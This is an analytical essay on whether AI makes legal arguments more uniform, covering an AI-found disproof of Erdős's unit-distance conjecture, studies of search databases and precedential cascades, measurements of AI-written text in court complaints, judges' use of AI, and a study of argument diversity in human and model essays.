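In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Points on a suitably scaled square grid give slightly more than n pairs. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, and that the maximum would be n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved this. For some fixed ε above zero, there are arrangements with arbitrarily large n that have at least n^(1+ε) pairs. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance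 Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and seven colleagues, gives a simplified proof in which ε can be about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Even an ε this small disproves the conjecture, which ruled out any fixed excess.

Erdős's grid uses one number system and more and more prime numbers. The model instead fixed the primes and used ever larger number systems. Will Sawin, one of the nine, explains that this was hard to see because replacing Erdős's number system with any other single one gives essentially the same bound, so nothing suggests that a sequence of them would do better.

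The mathematicians disagree about how original this was. Timothy Gowers notes that many of the ideas were already in the literature and thinks an expert would have needed only a few hints. Arul Shankar sees evidence that models can have "original ingenious ideas". Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematical work, says in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming".

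The disagreement hardly matters for law, because most new legal arguments are also recombinations. The essential-service theory applies an old statute about heat and water to a phone-operated lock. A lawyer usually wants an argument to build on existing law, since a judge will ask for authority.

The case also shows experts converging without AI. Gowers had thought a little about the problem and never considered trying to disprove the conjecture. Daniel Litt suggests that specialists may have anchored on a false belief, or lacked ideas from another field. The model looked for a counterexample in most of its recorded reasoning. A profession that has stopped questioning a rule might benefit from a tool that tries approaches its members wouldn't consider.

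Mathematics does have an advantage over law, because a proof is either valid or not. A model can try hundreds of unpromising ideas, and the one that works will stand out. A lawyer has no comparable test for choosing among a hundred theories about a lock. Melanie Matchett Wood warns that even in mathematics, it will often be easier for AI to convince people that it has a proof than to find a correct one.

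### What a model can find and what most users get

OpenAI's model had one famous problem and room to pursue unlikely ideas. Its result shows what a model can do when pushed, but it is weak evidence of what thousands of lawyers will receive by default when they ask for a draft on a deadline.

Youngblood and colleagues distinguish novelty, which is how far a single work departs from what came before, from diversity, which is how much the works in a set differ from one another. In one experiment they describe, people invented a toy using a brick and a fan. Every idea was unique when people worked without AI, but with ChatGPT, 94% of the ideas shared overlapping concepts, and nine people independently chose the name "Build-a-Breeze Castle". In related work, each person's own ideas were about as varied with ChatGPT as without it, and only the group's range narrowed. A lawyer who gets five good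 theories from a model therefore can't tell whether everyone else got the same five.

The default behavior of AI models can change. Using several models, or asking one for a range of answers, can recover some of the lost variety. Lawyers and developers also still have access to older briefs written by people.

Not every lawyer has to push AI for unusual arguments. Youngblood and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers placed three AI agents in the first generation of a chain of learners. The agents passed on a counterintuitive strategy that only about one person in 600 found alone, and it persisted through four later generations made up entirely of people. An unusual legal argument could spread similarly if one lawyer finds it with AI, files it and persuades a judge to adopt it in an opinion. Later lawyers could then find it in an ordinary search, even if no model suggests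 it by default.

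## The view that law wants convergence and had it before AI

A third position on AI and legal reasoning holds that convergence is often good for the law, and that lawyers and judges were converging long before language models. A hundred tenants with the same disabled lock and the same lease would probably prefer one clear rule to a hundred original arguments, and so would their landlords. No single author defends the whole position. The claim that convergence is good comes from writing on why courts value uniformity, and the claim that it predates AI comes largely from critics who found lawyers and judges thinking alike and regretted it.

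### Why courts value uniformity

Courts try to treat like cases alike. If two tenants are locked out after missing the same month's rent, and one judge orders the landlord to restore access while another refuses, the second tenant is worse off only because of which judge heard the case. People also need to predict what courts will do. A landlord considering phone-operated locks wants to know beforehand whether disabling one counts as an eviction.

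Precedent serves both aims. It also restrains judges and juries with idiosyncratic preferences, as *The Path Dependence of the Law* explains. But judges who follow precedent find it harder to adjust to new conditions. They may not even notice that conditions have changed, because a judge who sees nothing new in a case has little need to justify the result.

American courts already seem to fall short of their commitment to equal treatment and to giving reasons. According to *Is Unpublished Unequal* (2024), federal judges resolved more than 87% of appeals over five years through unpublished opinions, which set no precedent and typically give abbreviated reasons. An AI tool that helped judges explain these rulings consistently might serve both values, even if the explanations became more alike.

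Some reformers call for more standardization without mentioning AI. In the doctoral dissertation *Deliberate "Design"*, Khan (2026) argues that nobody ever designed Canada's legal system around evidence or the people who use it. Khan surveyed more than 800 people about courts and their decisions, and recommends standardized data gathering among other reforms. On Osgoode Hall Law School's website, Khan explains that judges' decisions contain countless facts about what drives people to court and how judges resolve their disputes, but nobody compiles these facts because the decisions vary so much in structure, length and precision. In an article for people who represent themselves in court, Khan says one purpose of written decisions is to help the law develop uniformly.

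Decisions can share a format without sharing the same arguments. If a template required every judge to list the grounds that a party raised but the judge did not rule on, the essential-service argument would stay on record even when the tenant won on quiet enjoyment.

*Resisting the Echo Chamber*, a column on the Canadian legal website Slaw, calls Khan's case compelling and agrees that some conformity is good, but objects to getting it from machines. Canadian judges may not delegate decisions to AI, but some use it to summarise the facts or the law, and the summary can end up in the judgment. The judge then moves "by degrees" from author to editor. The structures and phrases a model tends to use come from its training data and its developer's choices, and nobody chose them with the justice system in mind. The columnist wants any convergence among judges to come from their own reasoning.

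An example in the column shows why the source of uniformity matters. In a study it cites, ChatGPT wrote more than 140,000 legal memos and systematically recommended prosecution, even when the prompt took the defence's side or described clear constitutional violations. If prosecutors all relied on that model, they would treat defendants more consistently but less justly.

Uniformity is also less valuable where the law deliberately gives a judge a range of options, as it often does in sentencing. Daily Journal's *The Art of Judging in the Era of AI* warns of "discretion flattening", in which an accurate AI summary makes one permissible result look inevitable. Checking the summary for invented cases would not reveal this problem.

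Even Everhard and Nuara (2026), who criticize sameness in *The legal profession's monoculture trap in the AI age*, think it may be fine for routine work such as standard confidentiality agreements. They object to it in litigation and large deals, where clients pay for an advantage over the other side. They founded a law firm that sells senior lawyers' judgment, so they have an interest in the distinction. Still, they describe a plausible way for arguments to disappear, in which a lawyer drops a better but less common argument because it sounds odd beside what the models produce.

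Slaw's reply is right about machine defaults but probably too generous to the convergence law already had. It compares the defaults with thoughtful judges, but much of that convergence came from habit, publishers' indexes and the order in which cases happened to arrive.

### The publisher's headings

Lawyers have long distrusted originality. In a 2009 article quoted in a Slaw column, Duncan Webb wrote that only "the arrogant fool or the truly gifted" departs entirely from the established template.

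Their research tools reinforced this caution. For most of the twentieth century, American lawyers looked for cases in a digest, an index to points of law. Editors at West, the company behind Westlaw, wrote a short headnote for each point in an opinion and filed it under a topic and a numbered subheading called a key number. A lawyer who found the right key number could find similar points in other courts' decisions.

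This worked well if the editors had a heading for the idea. The tenant's lawyer would have looked under landlord and tenant and found cases on eviction and quiet enjoyment. Cases on what counts as an essential service might have been listed under another heading, with nothing in the index linking the two.

Delgado and Stefancic (1989), in *Why Do We Tell the Same Stories?*, argue that legal research tools make research easier but confine thought to "predetermined channels", so lawyers struggle to come up with truly novel ideas or even to imagine reform. They call this the triple helix dilemma, after DNA, because the tools help replicate the existing order. In a 2007 follow-up, which *Using Principles of Critical Information Theory to Teach Progressive Approaches* quotes, they recommend stepping back to ponder history, politics and the development of the case law, which a faster search engine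 would not do for lawyers.

Their claim is hard to test, since an argument that nobody thought of leaves no record. American courts also changed the law a great deal while lawyers were using digests, so the headings can't have stopped new ideas altogether. A language model might leave more room for new ideas than a digest, because it can connect a lock with a heating statute when no heading joins them. But a lawyer could read a digest's outline to see which categories its editors had chosen, and a model has no such outline.

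### What six databases found

The publisher's categories survived partly because they help people find relevant cases, even though full-text search was supposed to free lawyers from them. The new search software also favors some cases over others. *The Algorithm as a Human Artifact* (Mart, 2017) measured how much this matters.

Mart's team ran 50 keyword searches in Westlaw, Lexis Advance, Fastcase, Google Scholar, Ravel and Casetext. They limited each search to reported cases from one federal jurisdiction, so that the six collections would be nearly identical. They compared the top ten results for each search in each database, 3,000 in all. On average, 40% of the results appeared in only one database, 25% in two and 15% in three. About 7% appeared in all six.

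Research assistants judged 67% of Westlaw's results relevant and 57% of Lexis's. The other four services scored between 40% and 45%. The assistants agreed with one another only moderately, but Mart considers that about as much agreement as one can expect on such a subjective question.

These percentages imply that six lawyers running the same search in six different databases would see about 37 different cases among them, compared with ten if they all used the same database. Each lawyer would have good reason to choose Westlaw, which had the highest share of relevant results, but if they all did, the group would miss cases that only the other services ranked highly.

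Many of those extra cases were irrelevant, and a competent lawyer would refine the search. The study also measured the diversity of authorities rather than arguments, so a shared search tool might not reduce the number of arguments by as much.

A single tool's results also change over time. Mart searched four of the databases for "the right to receive information" in 2013 and again in 2016. Only three of Lexis's original top ten cases were still in its top ten in 2016, although all seven replacements had already been in the database in 2013.

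The study therefore counts against the claim that legal research was already uniform before AI. Lawyers shared a dominant classification system, but they could choose among search engines that returned different results. How many lawyers use the same model may matter more than how many use AI, particularly since Raghavan found that different models can rank the same answers very differently. Choice can also shrink without AI, as when LexisNexis bought Ravel in June 2017.

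### How early cases shape later ones

Path dependence means that a result depends on the steps that led to it as well as on present conditions. Hathaway (2001), in *Path Dependence in the Law*, distinguishes three versions of the theory, and the disabled lock can illustrate each.

The first, from economics, is increasing returns: each step in one direction makes the next step in that direction easier. Once a few tenants have won on quiet enjoyment, later lawyers can reuse their briefs, and judges already know the test. In the evolutionary version, from biology, short bursts of change interrupt long stable periods. Courts might leave the law of lockouts alone for decades, then rework it within a few years of phone-operated locks becoming common.

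The third version, from rational choice theory, concerns the order in which courts hear cases. If the first case about a disabled lock involves a family shut out in January, a judge may well accept that a working lock is an essential service, and later courts may extend the rule to holiday flats. If the first case involves a holiday flat in June, the judge may reject the argument, and the family's lawyer will later have to overcome that decision.

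The law does sometimes abandon an established approach. *Path Dependence and Legal Development* explains that the scope for change depends on how "embedded" an approach is, meaning how many other parts of the law rely on it. For example, a rule about phone-operated locks should be easier to change than the definition of a lease.

AI could strengthen increasing returns by making the standard argument almost effortless to draft, unless easier research also leads lawyers to file more unusual arguments.

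### Why several courts consider the same question

The federal courts reach uniformity slowly and often disagree on the way. The twelve regional appeals courts, or circuits, don't bind one another. The US Supreme Court can settle their disagreements, but it decides few cases. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Court of Appeals* (2026) counts 68 argued cases in each of two recent terms, compared with thousands of precedential appeals-court decisions a year.

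Taboni (2025), in *The Path of Law*, collected more than 1,300 appeals-court decisions on questions that were new to the deciding court. The courts split on 35% of the issues. These splits are a problem because federal law then varies from place to place, and the Supreme Court often leaves the conflict unresolved. But they also give the Supreme Court several worked-out answers to compare. Bruhl (2014), in *Following Lower-Court Precedent*, points out that the Court is rarely the first to consider a legal question, so it can learn from the lower courts. Bruhl asks whether it should give weight to their views.

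The answer depends on whether the lower courts reached those views independently. Suppose three judges decide a question that has a right answer, each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. All three are right 34.3% of the time (0.7³), and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time (3 × 0.7² × 0.3), so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. If all three follow one source that is right 70% of the time, the majority is right only 70% of the time.

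Agreement also becomes weaker evidence. The three independent judges are unanimous in 37% of cases, and they are right in about 93% of those. Judges who follow a single source are always unanimous but right only 70% of the time. Everhard and Nuara see the same danger when opposing lawyers use one model, since neither lawyer is then well placed to catch the other's errors.

Relying on a shared source can also be more accurate than judging independently. If the source is right 85% of the time, judges who copy it will do better than three independent judges who are each right 70% of the time. But when the source is wrong, all the judges who copy it will be wrong, and nobody will have written down the better answer. The example fits best where the answer can be checked against something other than the judges' opinions, such as whether a brief describes a cited case accurately.

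On contested questions, disagreement is useful in a different way, because it keeps the losing argument available. In *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), the Supreme Court held that tapping a telephone line was not a search under the Constitution, because the agents had not physically entered the defendants' property. Justice Louis Brandeis dissented, arguing that the Constitution also protected privacy against newer methods of intrusion. Anyone who looked up the rule could also read his argument against it during the 39 years before the Court abandoned the physical entry requirement in *Katz v. United States* (1967).

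### When courts follow one another

In a precedential cascade, even careful courts have good reason to follow earlier rulings, so their own rulings no longer reveal what they would have concluded alone. Daughety and Reinganum (1999), in *Stampede to Judgment*, model appeals courts that each have some private information about how a supreme court would read the law. Each court also sees what earlier courts decided, and later courts rely more and more on those decisions.

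In a simplified version, each court's own reading matches the supreme court's 70% of the time, and courts see one another's rulings but not the readings behind them. The first court follows its own reading. If the second court's reading conflicts with the first court's ruling, the evidence is evenly balanced, and we assume the second court also follows its own reading.

If the first two rulings agree, a third court with the opposite reading has two readings against one. The odds that the earlier courts are right are

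(0.7/0.3)² × (0.3/0.7) = 7/3

which is a 70% chance. The third court therefore follows them whatever its own reading says. The fourth court learns nothing from the third's ruling, so it faces the same choice and does the same.

If the first two courts disagree, their rulings cancel out and the process starts again. The first pair to agree is wrong with probability 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49), or about 15.5%, and if it is wrong, every later court repeats the error. If thirteen courts each followed their own reading instead, the majority would be wrong only about 6% of the time. Unlike the feedback loop that Qiu and colleagues modelled, this process doesn't require anyone to count the same evidence twice.

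Daughety and Reinganum add that such errors may last, because supreme courts rarely review questions on which the lower courts agree. Their example is a law that six circuits upheld before the Supreme Court found a basic provision unconstitutional. The description fits the Coal Act of 1992, which made companies pay for retired miners' health care. When a sixth circuit heard a challenge to the act, in *Eastern Enterprises v. Chater*, Judge Selya called the company's constitutional arguments "retreads" that had already lost in five others, but the company won in the Supreme Court in 1998.

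The case is weaker evidence of herding than it first appears. Only four justices accepted the argument that the law took the company's property without compensation. Justice Anthony Kennedy, who cast the fifth vote, rejected that argument and relied on due process, so most of the Court agreed with the six circuits on the property question. Those circuits might also have reached the same result without seeing one another's decisions.

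Taboni looked at the order of decisions to try to tell whether courts were following one another or agreeing independently. If courts ignored one another, a court's place in the sequence shouldn't affect its chance of creating a split. The data didn't fit that pattern, so courts do seem to learn from their peers. But they don't simply obey them, since a third of new issues end in a split. Former law clerks told Taboni that their judges used other courts' decisions as guides and then did what they thought best.

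Talley's *Precedential Cascades* (1999) considers the older hope that judge-made law converges on efficient rules, much as markets settle on prices. Critics had already objected that judges don't suffer the consequences of a bad rule and that the disputes reaching court may be unrepresentative. Cascades are another reason for doubt, because many courts can adopt a rule that only the first few have tested.

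Written reasons provide some protection because a judge can read an earlier opinion and find its reasoning weak, whereas later courts in the simplified model see only who won. This helps only if judges weigh the reasons. In Bloomberg Law's *Judges Should Avoid Herd Mentality and a Default to Precedent* (2023), Judge Moukawsher complains that courts deciding whether Covid-19 had physically damaged insured property instead counted earlier rulings and treated the one court that disagreed as an outlier.

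AI could weaken this protection. If models produce persuasive reasons for almost any ruling, as Re expects, the next court will learn less from a well-reasoned opinion about how carefully the first court thought. Courts that took their first reading of a question from the same model might also agree without following one another. They would agree often whatever order they ruled in, so a test based on sequence could wrongly count their agreement as independent judgment.

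## How much AI-written text is entering the legal record

The fear that models will learn from briefs written by other models assumes that a good deal of AI-written text enters court records. Re's prediction that judicial opinions will become more plentiful assumes that judges write with AI. The amount of AI-written text need not matter to people who think the law converged long ago. Researchers have measured this text mainly in complaints, the documents that start lawsuits. In a complaint, the plaintiff (the person suing) describes what happened, names the legal claims and asks for a remedy, usually with far less argument than in a brief.

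### A random sample of federal complaints

Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, sampled 1,600 federal civil complaints, 200 from each year from 2019 to 2026. They picked a random day, then a random civil case from that day, and took the first document on its docket if RECAP had a copy. They kept the document if its description matched "complaint" or "petition" and it had at least 500 characters of text. They then removed the header that PACER adds and ran the remaining text through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text. They flagged a complaint if Pangram reported any probability above zero that AI had generated its contents.

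Pangram flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022. It flagged 1.0% of those from 2023 and 3.5% of those from 2024. The share then tripled to 10.5% in 2025 and reached 18.0% in early 2026. The last figure is 36 of 200 complaints, so sampling error alone gives a 95% range of about 13% to 24%.

The 18% is a share of complaints filed with or without a lawyer, because Shah and Levy sampled both. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution* describes this group correctly, reporting that one in five of all complaints contains AI text. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* mistakenly describes all 1,600 documents as filings by people without lawyers. Such filings are underrepresented in the sample because the people who supply RECAP's copies are disproportionately lawyers, journalists and researchers. If people without lawyers use AI more than lawyers do, the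 true share for the federal courts is higher than 18%.

This bias matters less for AI training, because developers download RECAP itself, and a sample of its complaints is a fair guide to what a corpus built from it would contain. Pangram flagged 67 of the 1,600 complaints across all eight years, or about 4%. The corpus would also include complaints from before 2019, which would lower the share further. A model trained on the whole archive would still learn mostly from complaints that people wrote, though the AI-written share is rising quickly.

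### Complaints by people without lawyers

*The New Pro Se* covers only people who represent themselves, and it uses stylistic features instead of a commercial detector. AI-written prose tends to have more even sentence lengths, more telltale words, and a more varied vocabulary within short passages. The study ranks every complaint on these three features and flags it if the ranks average above the 75th percentile. Some complaints scored that high before ChatGPT existed, so the study subtracts this baseline.

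After ChatGPT's release, the flagged share rose by 13.9 percentage points among complaints that litigants wrote without a court form and by 4.3 points among those on standard forms. The first figure is 15.4 points with a looser cutoff and 10.3 with a stricter one.

The 13.9 figure can't be compared directly with Shah and Levy's 18% because it is an average over the period from ChatGPT's release to the 2025 fiscal year, and it covers only civil rights cases and a mixed category of claims under other statutes. The researchers chose these categories partly because pro se filing had risen sharply in them.

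The flagged share closely tracked the number of people using ChatGPT each week, but any two steadily rising series will track each other. A better check is whether the three features appear together. Before ChatGPT, complaints that scored high on all three were 1.33 times as common as they would have been if the features were unrelated, and afterwards they were 2.60 times as common. A general drift in how people write could have changed one of the features, but would be less likely to bring all three together in the same documents.

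Among complaints not written on a form, flagged complaints had a median of 6.01 citations per 1,000 words, compared with 4.40 for unflagged complaints from the same period and 3.98 for complaints from before ChatGPT. On standard forms, flagged complaints cited less than the others. Denser citation could bring a wider range of authorities before the courts or more references to the same leading cases. The study can't show which is happening because it counts citations without comparing the cases they name.

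About 79% of the flagged complaints not written on forms came from people who hadn't appeared in the sample before, compared with 70% of the unflagged ones. Some of these new filers may be bringing disputes that courts rarely saw before, but they may also be asking the same few models what to claim.

### Why more people are suing without a lawyer

For almost two decades, people without lawyers brought or defended about 11% of non-prisoner federal civil cases. By the 2025 fiscal year, the share was 16.8%. Shah and Levy count 41,490 such cases that year, compared with an average of 23,210 a year before 2023, while the number of cases in which both sides had lawyers stayed roughly flat. The increase is concentrated in areas such as civil rights, consumer credit and foreclosure, where preparing a case is largely a matter of organising the facts well, and there was almost no increase in patent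 and securities cases.

Georgetown Law objects that this doesn't prove AI caused the surge. Filings had been rising since 2021, household debt was growing, and self-represented filings had also climbed between 2008 and 2012. The biggest yearly jump came in 2025, when the federal government was cutting back the agencies that sue on behalf of people who can't afford to. Shah and Levy say they don't identify a causal effect, although they call the increase "technology-driven" in their conclusion.

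Debt is a weak explanation for this rise. People who fall behind on debts usually become defendants, but nearly all the growth came from plaintiffs, and the number of cases with only a self-represented defendant fell. *The New Pro Se* also found that the share of self-represented litigants with a fee waiver, which courts grant to people who can't afford the filing fee, dropped from 42.3% to 35.9%. The retreat of federal agencies is a better explanation, since it would turn people into plaintiffs. But the pro se share had already reached 14.5% in the 2024 fiscal year, before the cuts that Georgetown Law describes.

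Why people sue matters less for the legal record than for court policy. A tenant who drafts her complaint with ChatGPT adds AI-written text to the record whether she sued because no agency would help her or for some other reason.

### How far to trust a detector

Georgetown Law's criticism of the detector, Pangram, is more relevant here. Pangram is proprietary, and the working paper that Shah and Levy cite for its accuracy didn't test it on legal text. Detectors can wrongly flag writing by non-native English speakers and miss AI text that someone has paraphrased or mixed with their own writing. In one study that Georgetown Law cites, paraphrasing cut detection accuracy from 70.3% to 4.6%.

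Pangram flagged only one in 800 of Shah and Levy's older complaints, nearly all of which predate ChatGPT. That answers much of the worry about false alarms on legal text. But few filings by self-represented people reach RECAP, so the test doesn't rule out more false alarms among those who write English as a second language. It also doesn't measure how much AI text Pangram misses.

A standard correction shows how much that could matter:

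true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Pangram flagged 18% of the complaints, and its false-alarm rate is 1 in 800. In the working paper, it missed at most 3.8% of AI text. If it does as well on complaints, at most about 18.6% of them are AI-written. If it catches only half of the AI-written complaints, the true share is about 36%.

There are good reasons to doubt that the higher detection rate applies to legal documents. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* explains that legal writing has a narrow vocabulary and repeats standard passages, which gives a detector less evidence to use. Detector companies also may not have trained their products on legal documents. When the Stanford researchers ran one detector on the same set of 2026 complaints from Santa Clara County, California, it flagged from 10% to 98% of them, depending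 on the settings. Pangram and another detector either failed to identify the AI text automatically or needed extensive tuning.

To calibrate the tools, the researchers needed filings they knew AI had helped write. They used legal researcher Damien Charlotin's database of cases in which judges had caught parties citing fictitious authorities. They then estimated what share of other filings resembled these more than they resembled filings from before ChatGPT.

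By this measure, the share of Santa Clara complaints drafted with AI assistance rose from near zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. Among self-represented people, it rose from 19% in 2024 to 72% in 2026, according to Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026). About a third of lawyers' complaints also showed signs of AI.

Stanford HAI calls these estimates conservative, and they probably are, because the method seems most likely to miss the most careful users of AI. Someone who files an invented case has usually pasted in a model's answer without much checking. A lawyer who rewrites the draft and looks up every citation will produce a document less like the ones in the database.

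State courts handle nearly all American cases, but the evidence is thinnest there. The Stanford team studied four of them. The headline figure excludes debt collection suits, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers*, although Georgetown Law points to evidence that companies use AI to file those suits in bulk. New civil cases in state courts rose from 11.3 million in 2022 to 12.5 million in 2023, but a researcher at the National Center for State Courts told Law360 that administrators don't know whether AI caused the increase (*More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts*).

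The Santa Clara figures also don't measure how much training data is AI-written. RECAP covers only federal courts, so a developer who downloads it gets none of these complaints.

All three measurements are based on wording, so they miss a lawyer who takes her claims from a model but writes every sentence herself. They may also flag a lawyer who thinks of the essential-service claim herself and has a model tidy her prose. The share of complaints whose legal theories came from AI could therefore be higher or lower than the flagged share.

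### Briefs, the missing measurement

Shah and Levy, *The New Pro Se* and the Stanford team all sampled complaints. None gives a figure for lawyers' briefs, which matter most to a dispute about legal argument, and no published figure seems to exist.

Indirect evidence suggests substantial AI use. If lawyers draft a third of their complaints in one county with AI's help, they probably use it for some briefs too. Shah and Levy also found more activity in cases where both sides have lawyers, with the average number of docket entries in the first 180 days rising from 18.2 before ChatGPT to 22.5 in the second quarter of 2025. They suggest that lawyers are also using AI, but docket entries include court orders and scheduling notices, and counting them can't show who or what wrote the documents.

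Counts of invented citations are less useful for measuring how much AI-written text enters the legal record, because they include only errors that somebody caught. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn examines 114 cases in which lawyers submitted the filings. A lawyer who uses AI for every brief and checks every citation never appears in these counts, and the totals could rise partly because judges and opponents have learned to look for invented citations.

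*Commit or Abstain?* describes a federal court's review, in October 2026, of filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. The AI had supplied part of the filings' legal content, as well as any wording.

Researchers could measure AI text in briefs with material they already have. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), a test of tools that detect false citations, uses appeals-court briefs from CourtListener only through the end of 2021, to reduce the risk of including AI text. Those briefs could serve as a baseline for newer ones, much as Shah and Levy used complaints from 2019 to 2022.

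### Judges and their staff

Few federal judges report drafting with AI. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) surveyed a random sample of 502 judges and received 112 responses. More than 60% of respondents had used AI, 30% had used it for legal research, and 1.8% had used it to draft documents for filing in a case.

The 1.8% figure represents two judges, if every respondent answered the question. With so few judges, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 6%, and it applies only to the kind of judge who answers such a survey. Nearly four in five of those surveyed didn't respond. Judges who like AI may have been more willing to respond, while any who let it write their opinions had a reason to keep quiet.

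Judges may also not know when their staff use AI. In 2025 Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey and Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi each withdrew an opinion that contained made-up citations. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations* (2025) explains that an intern and a law clerk had used generative AI and that the judges hadn't caught the errors. Before the errors were found, either judge could honestly have told a survey that he didn't draft with AI.

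Both judges replaced the original rulings on the docket with corrected ones. Charles Grassley, the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, questioned the switch. According to The Washington Times (2025), the judges said that flawed opinions shouldn't stay on the public docket and that their clerks' offices still hold the first versions. Replacing an opinion doesn't remove copies that people have already downloaded, so a faulty one could remain in a private database or a training corpus.

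The rules on judges' use of AI look looser than some accounts suggest. Shah and Levy write that guidance from 2024 prohibits federal judges from drafting opinions with AI. In July 2025, the courts' administrative office issued interim guidance that called for accountability and review but didn't discourage the use of AI, The Washington Times reports. The interim guidance also doesn't require judges to disclose their use of AI, according to heise's *AI Garbage Exposed in US Judgments*.

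By March 2026, judges were trying AI for jury instructions, questions to ask at hearings and procedural histories (summaries of what has happened in a case so far), according to Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026). AI could write every procedural history without contributing a legal argument, but a summary that omits one of a party's claims could affect the judge's decision.

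Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how much text in federal opinions is AI-written, though Lessig (2026), in *Against AI-Shaming v2*, had written about the rise of AI-written opinions by December 2026. Any measurement will have to account for judges quoting and paraphrasing the parties' filings, since a passage that a model wrote for a lawyer can reach an opinion even if nobody in the judge's chambers used AI.

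### Volume and influence

Most of the AI text that researchers have counted is in documents that lawyers rarely cite, such as complaints. A complaint sets out one side's claims, and few people have a reason to read it once the case is over. *The New Pro Se* found that, among closed cases that hadn't used a standard form, 48% of those with AI-flagged complaints ended before the defendant answered, compared with 39% of those with unflagged complaints.

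A single court opinion can affect what later lawyers cite far more than a large number of complaints. A thousand lawsuits over disabled locks, all with AI-drafted complaints, might settle without producing a ruling to cite. But if an appeals court rules in one AI-drafted opinion that a lock is an essential service, the trial courts below it must follow that ruling. The opinions that Neals and Wingate withdrew came from trial courts, so they wouldn't have bound other judges, but lawyers elsewhere could have cited them as persuasive.

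The volume of AI-written text matters more for training than for citation, because a model learns from text whether or not anyone cites it. In a corpus like the one Bommarito and colleagues built, filings far outweigh opinions, so AI-written complaints could shift what later models suggest without changing the case law. Developers can reduce this effect by giving opinions more weight than filings in the training data.

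A complaint that no one cites can also affect case law by leaving out a claim, because courts mostly rule on the claims that parties raise. If 72% of self-represented tenants draft with AI and their models all suggest a quiet enjoyment claim, few judges in those cases will rule on whether a lock is an essential service.

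## Whether AI-written arguments are less varied than human ones

If most self-represented tenants draft with AI, courts will hear fewer theories about door locks only if the models keep suggesting the same ones. The most direct test of whether models repeat arguments this way uses opinion essays instead of legal documents. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compares what people and models wrote on the same contested questions. The title is the paper's term for the tendency of different models to return to the same few arguments.

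### Essays on the same question

The human essays came from the New York Times and the Boston Review. The Times's Room for Debate, which ended in 2018, invited several writers to answer one question in a few hundred words. The Boston Review's forums publish longer replies to a lead essay. Kim and colleagues dropped questions whose answers change quickly, which left 1,039 essays from 195 Times debates and 448 from 61 Boston Review forums. Five models, from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and MiniMax families, then wrote 23,381 essays on the same questions.

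Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, extracted each essay's main argument and its sub-arguments, which are the reasons and evidence behind the main one. It then compared pairs of arguments within each debate and labelled each pair as equivalent, strongly overlapping, weakly overlapping or different. Kim and colleagues counted equivalent and strongly overlapping pairs as matches. Two of them also labelled 100 pairs of main arguments by hand, and Gemini's match decisions were the same as each researcher's for 93% of the pairs.

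The unique rate is the share of arguments that nobody else in the group makes. Larger groups offer more chances of a match, so Kim and colleagues calculate the rate for samples of equal size:

U = (1/n) Σ C(n − 1 − dᵢ, m − 1) / C(n − 1, m − 1)

In this formula, n is the number of arguments in the group, m is the sample size, dᵢ is the number of other arguments that match argument i, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Each fraction is the chance that a random sample containing argument i contains none of its matches. Suppose nine lawyers each write an argument about the disabled lock, and two of them base their arguments on essential services. If a sample of five includes one of those two arguments, there are 70 ways to choose the other four, and 35 of them leave out its match. Each essential-services argument therefore counts as half unique.

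In the Times debates, 65.3% of the human main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of those from models given only the question. In the Boston Review forums, the rates were 78.6% and 18.4%, and the human rate was higher in 58 of the 61 forums.

One debate was about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models generated the argument that people should keep up basic hygiene but stop pursuing total sterility. Two of the nine human writers said much the same. Others wrote about religious purification, the futility of rigid rules in suburban life, and how ideas of hygiene differ between cultures. Across the Times debates, 77% of the models' arguments matched something that at least one person had written.

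Essays with the same main argument can still support it differently. Kim and colleagues compared the reasons given by people and models in 16 Times debates where enough of both defended the same position. Of the human sub-arguments, 41.0% were unique, compared with 9.1% of the models'. People more often named a particular case, such as the flooding from Hurricane Sandy, while models tended to cite unnamed research or general principles. Similarly, two briefs could both argue quiet enjoyment, but one might rely on the wording of the lease and the other on the night the tenant spent outside. A count of main theories would miss this difference.

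### How much the design exaggerates the gap

The 3.4% figure comes from an uneven comparison. Each model wrote several essays on a question, but Kim and colleagues reduced them to one representative main argument per model, then compared those five arguments with those of individual human writers.

Representing each model by its most common argument can create a gap where none exists. Suppose every lawyer and every model chooses quiet enjoyment 80% of the time and each of four other arguments 5% of the time. Among five lawyers picked at random, about 16% of the arguments would be unique on average. Five models, each represented by its most common argument, would all give quiet enjoyment, so none of their arguments would be unique.

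It probably doesn't explain most of the gap, though. In a typical Times debate, each model wrote only about five essays, so if the models' arguments had been as varied as the human ones, the models' representatives would often have differed by chance.

The choice of human writers also widens the gap. Editors who stage a debate look for people who will disagree. A hundred tenants' lawyers would all want the same result and have to cite the same statutes, so their unique rate would surely be well below 65.3%, with or without AI. Kim and colleagues warn that their findings may not carry over to legal reasoning. This problem affects the comparison of sub-arguments less, because that comparison covers only writers who had already reached the same position.

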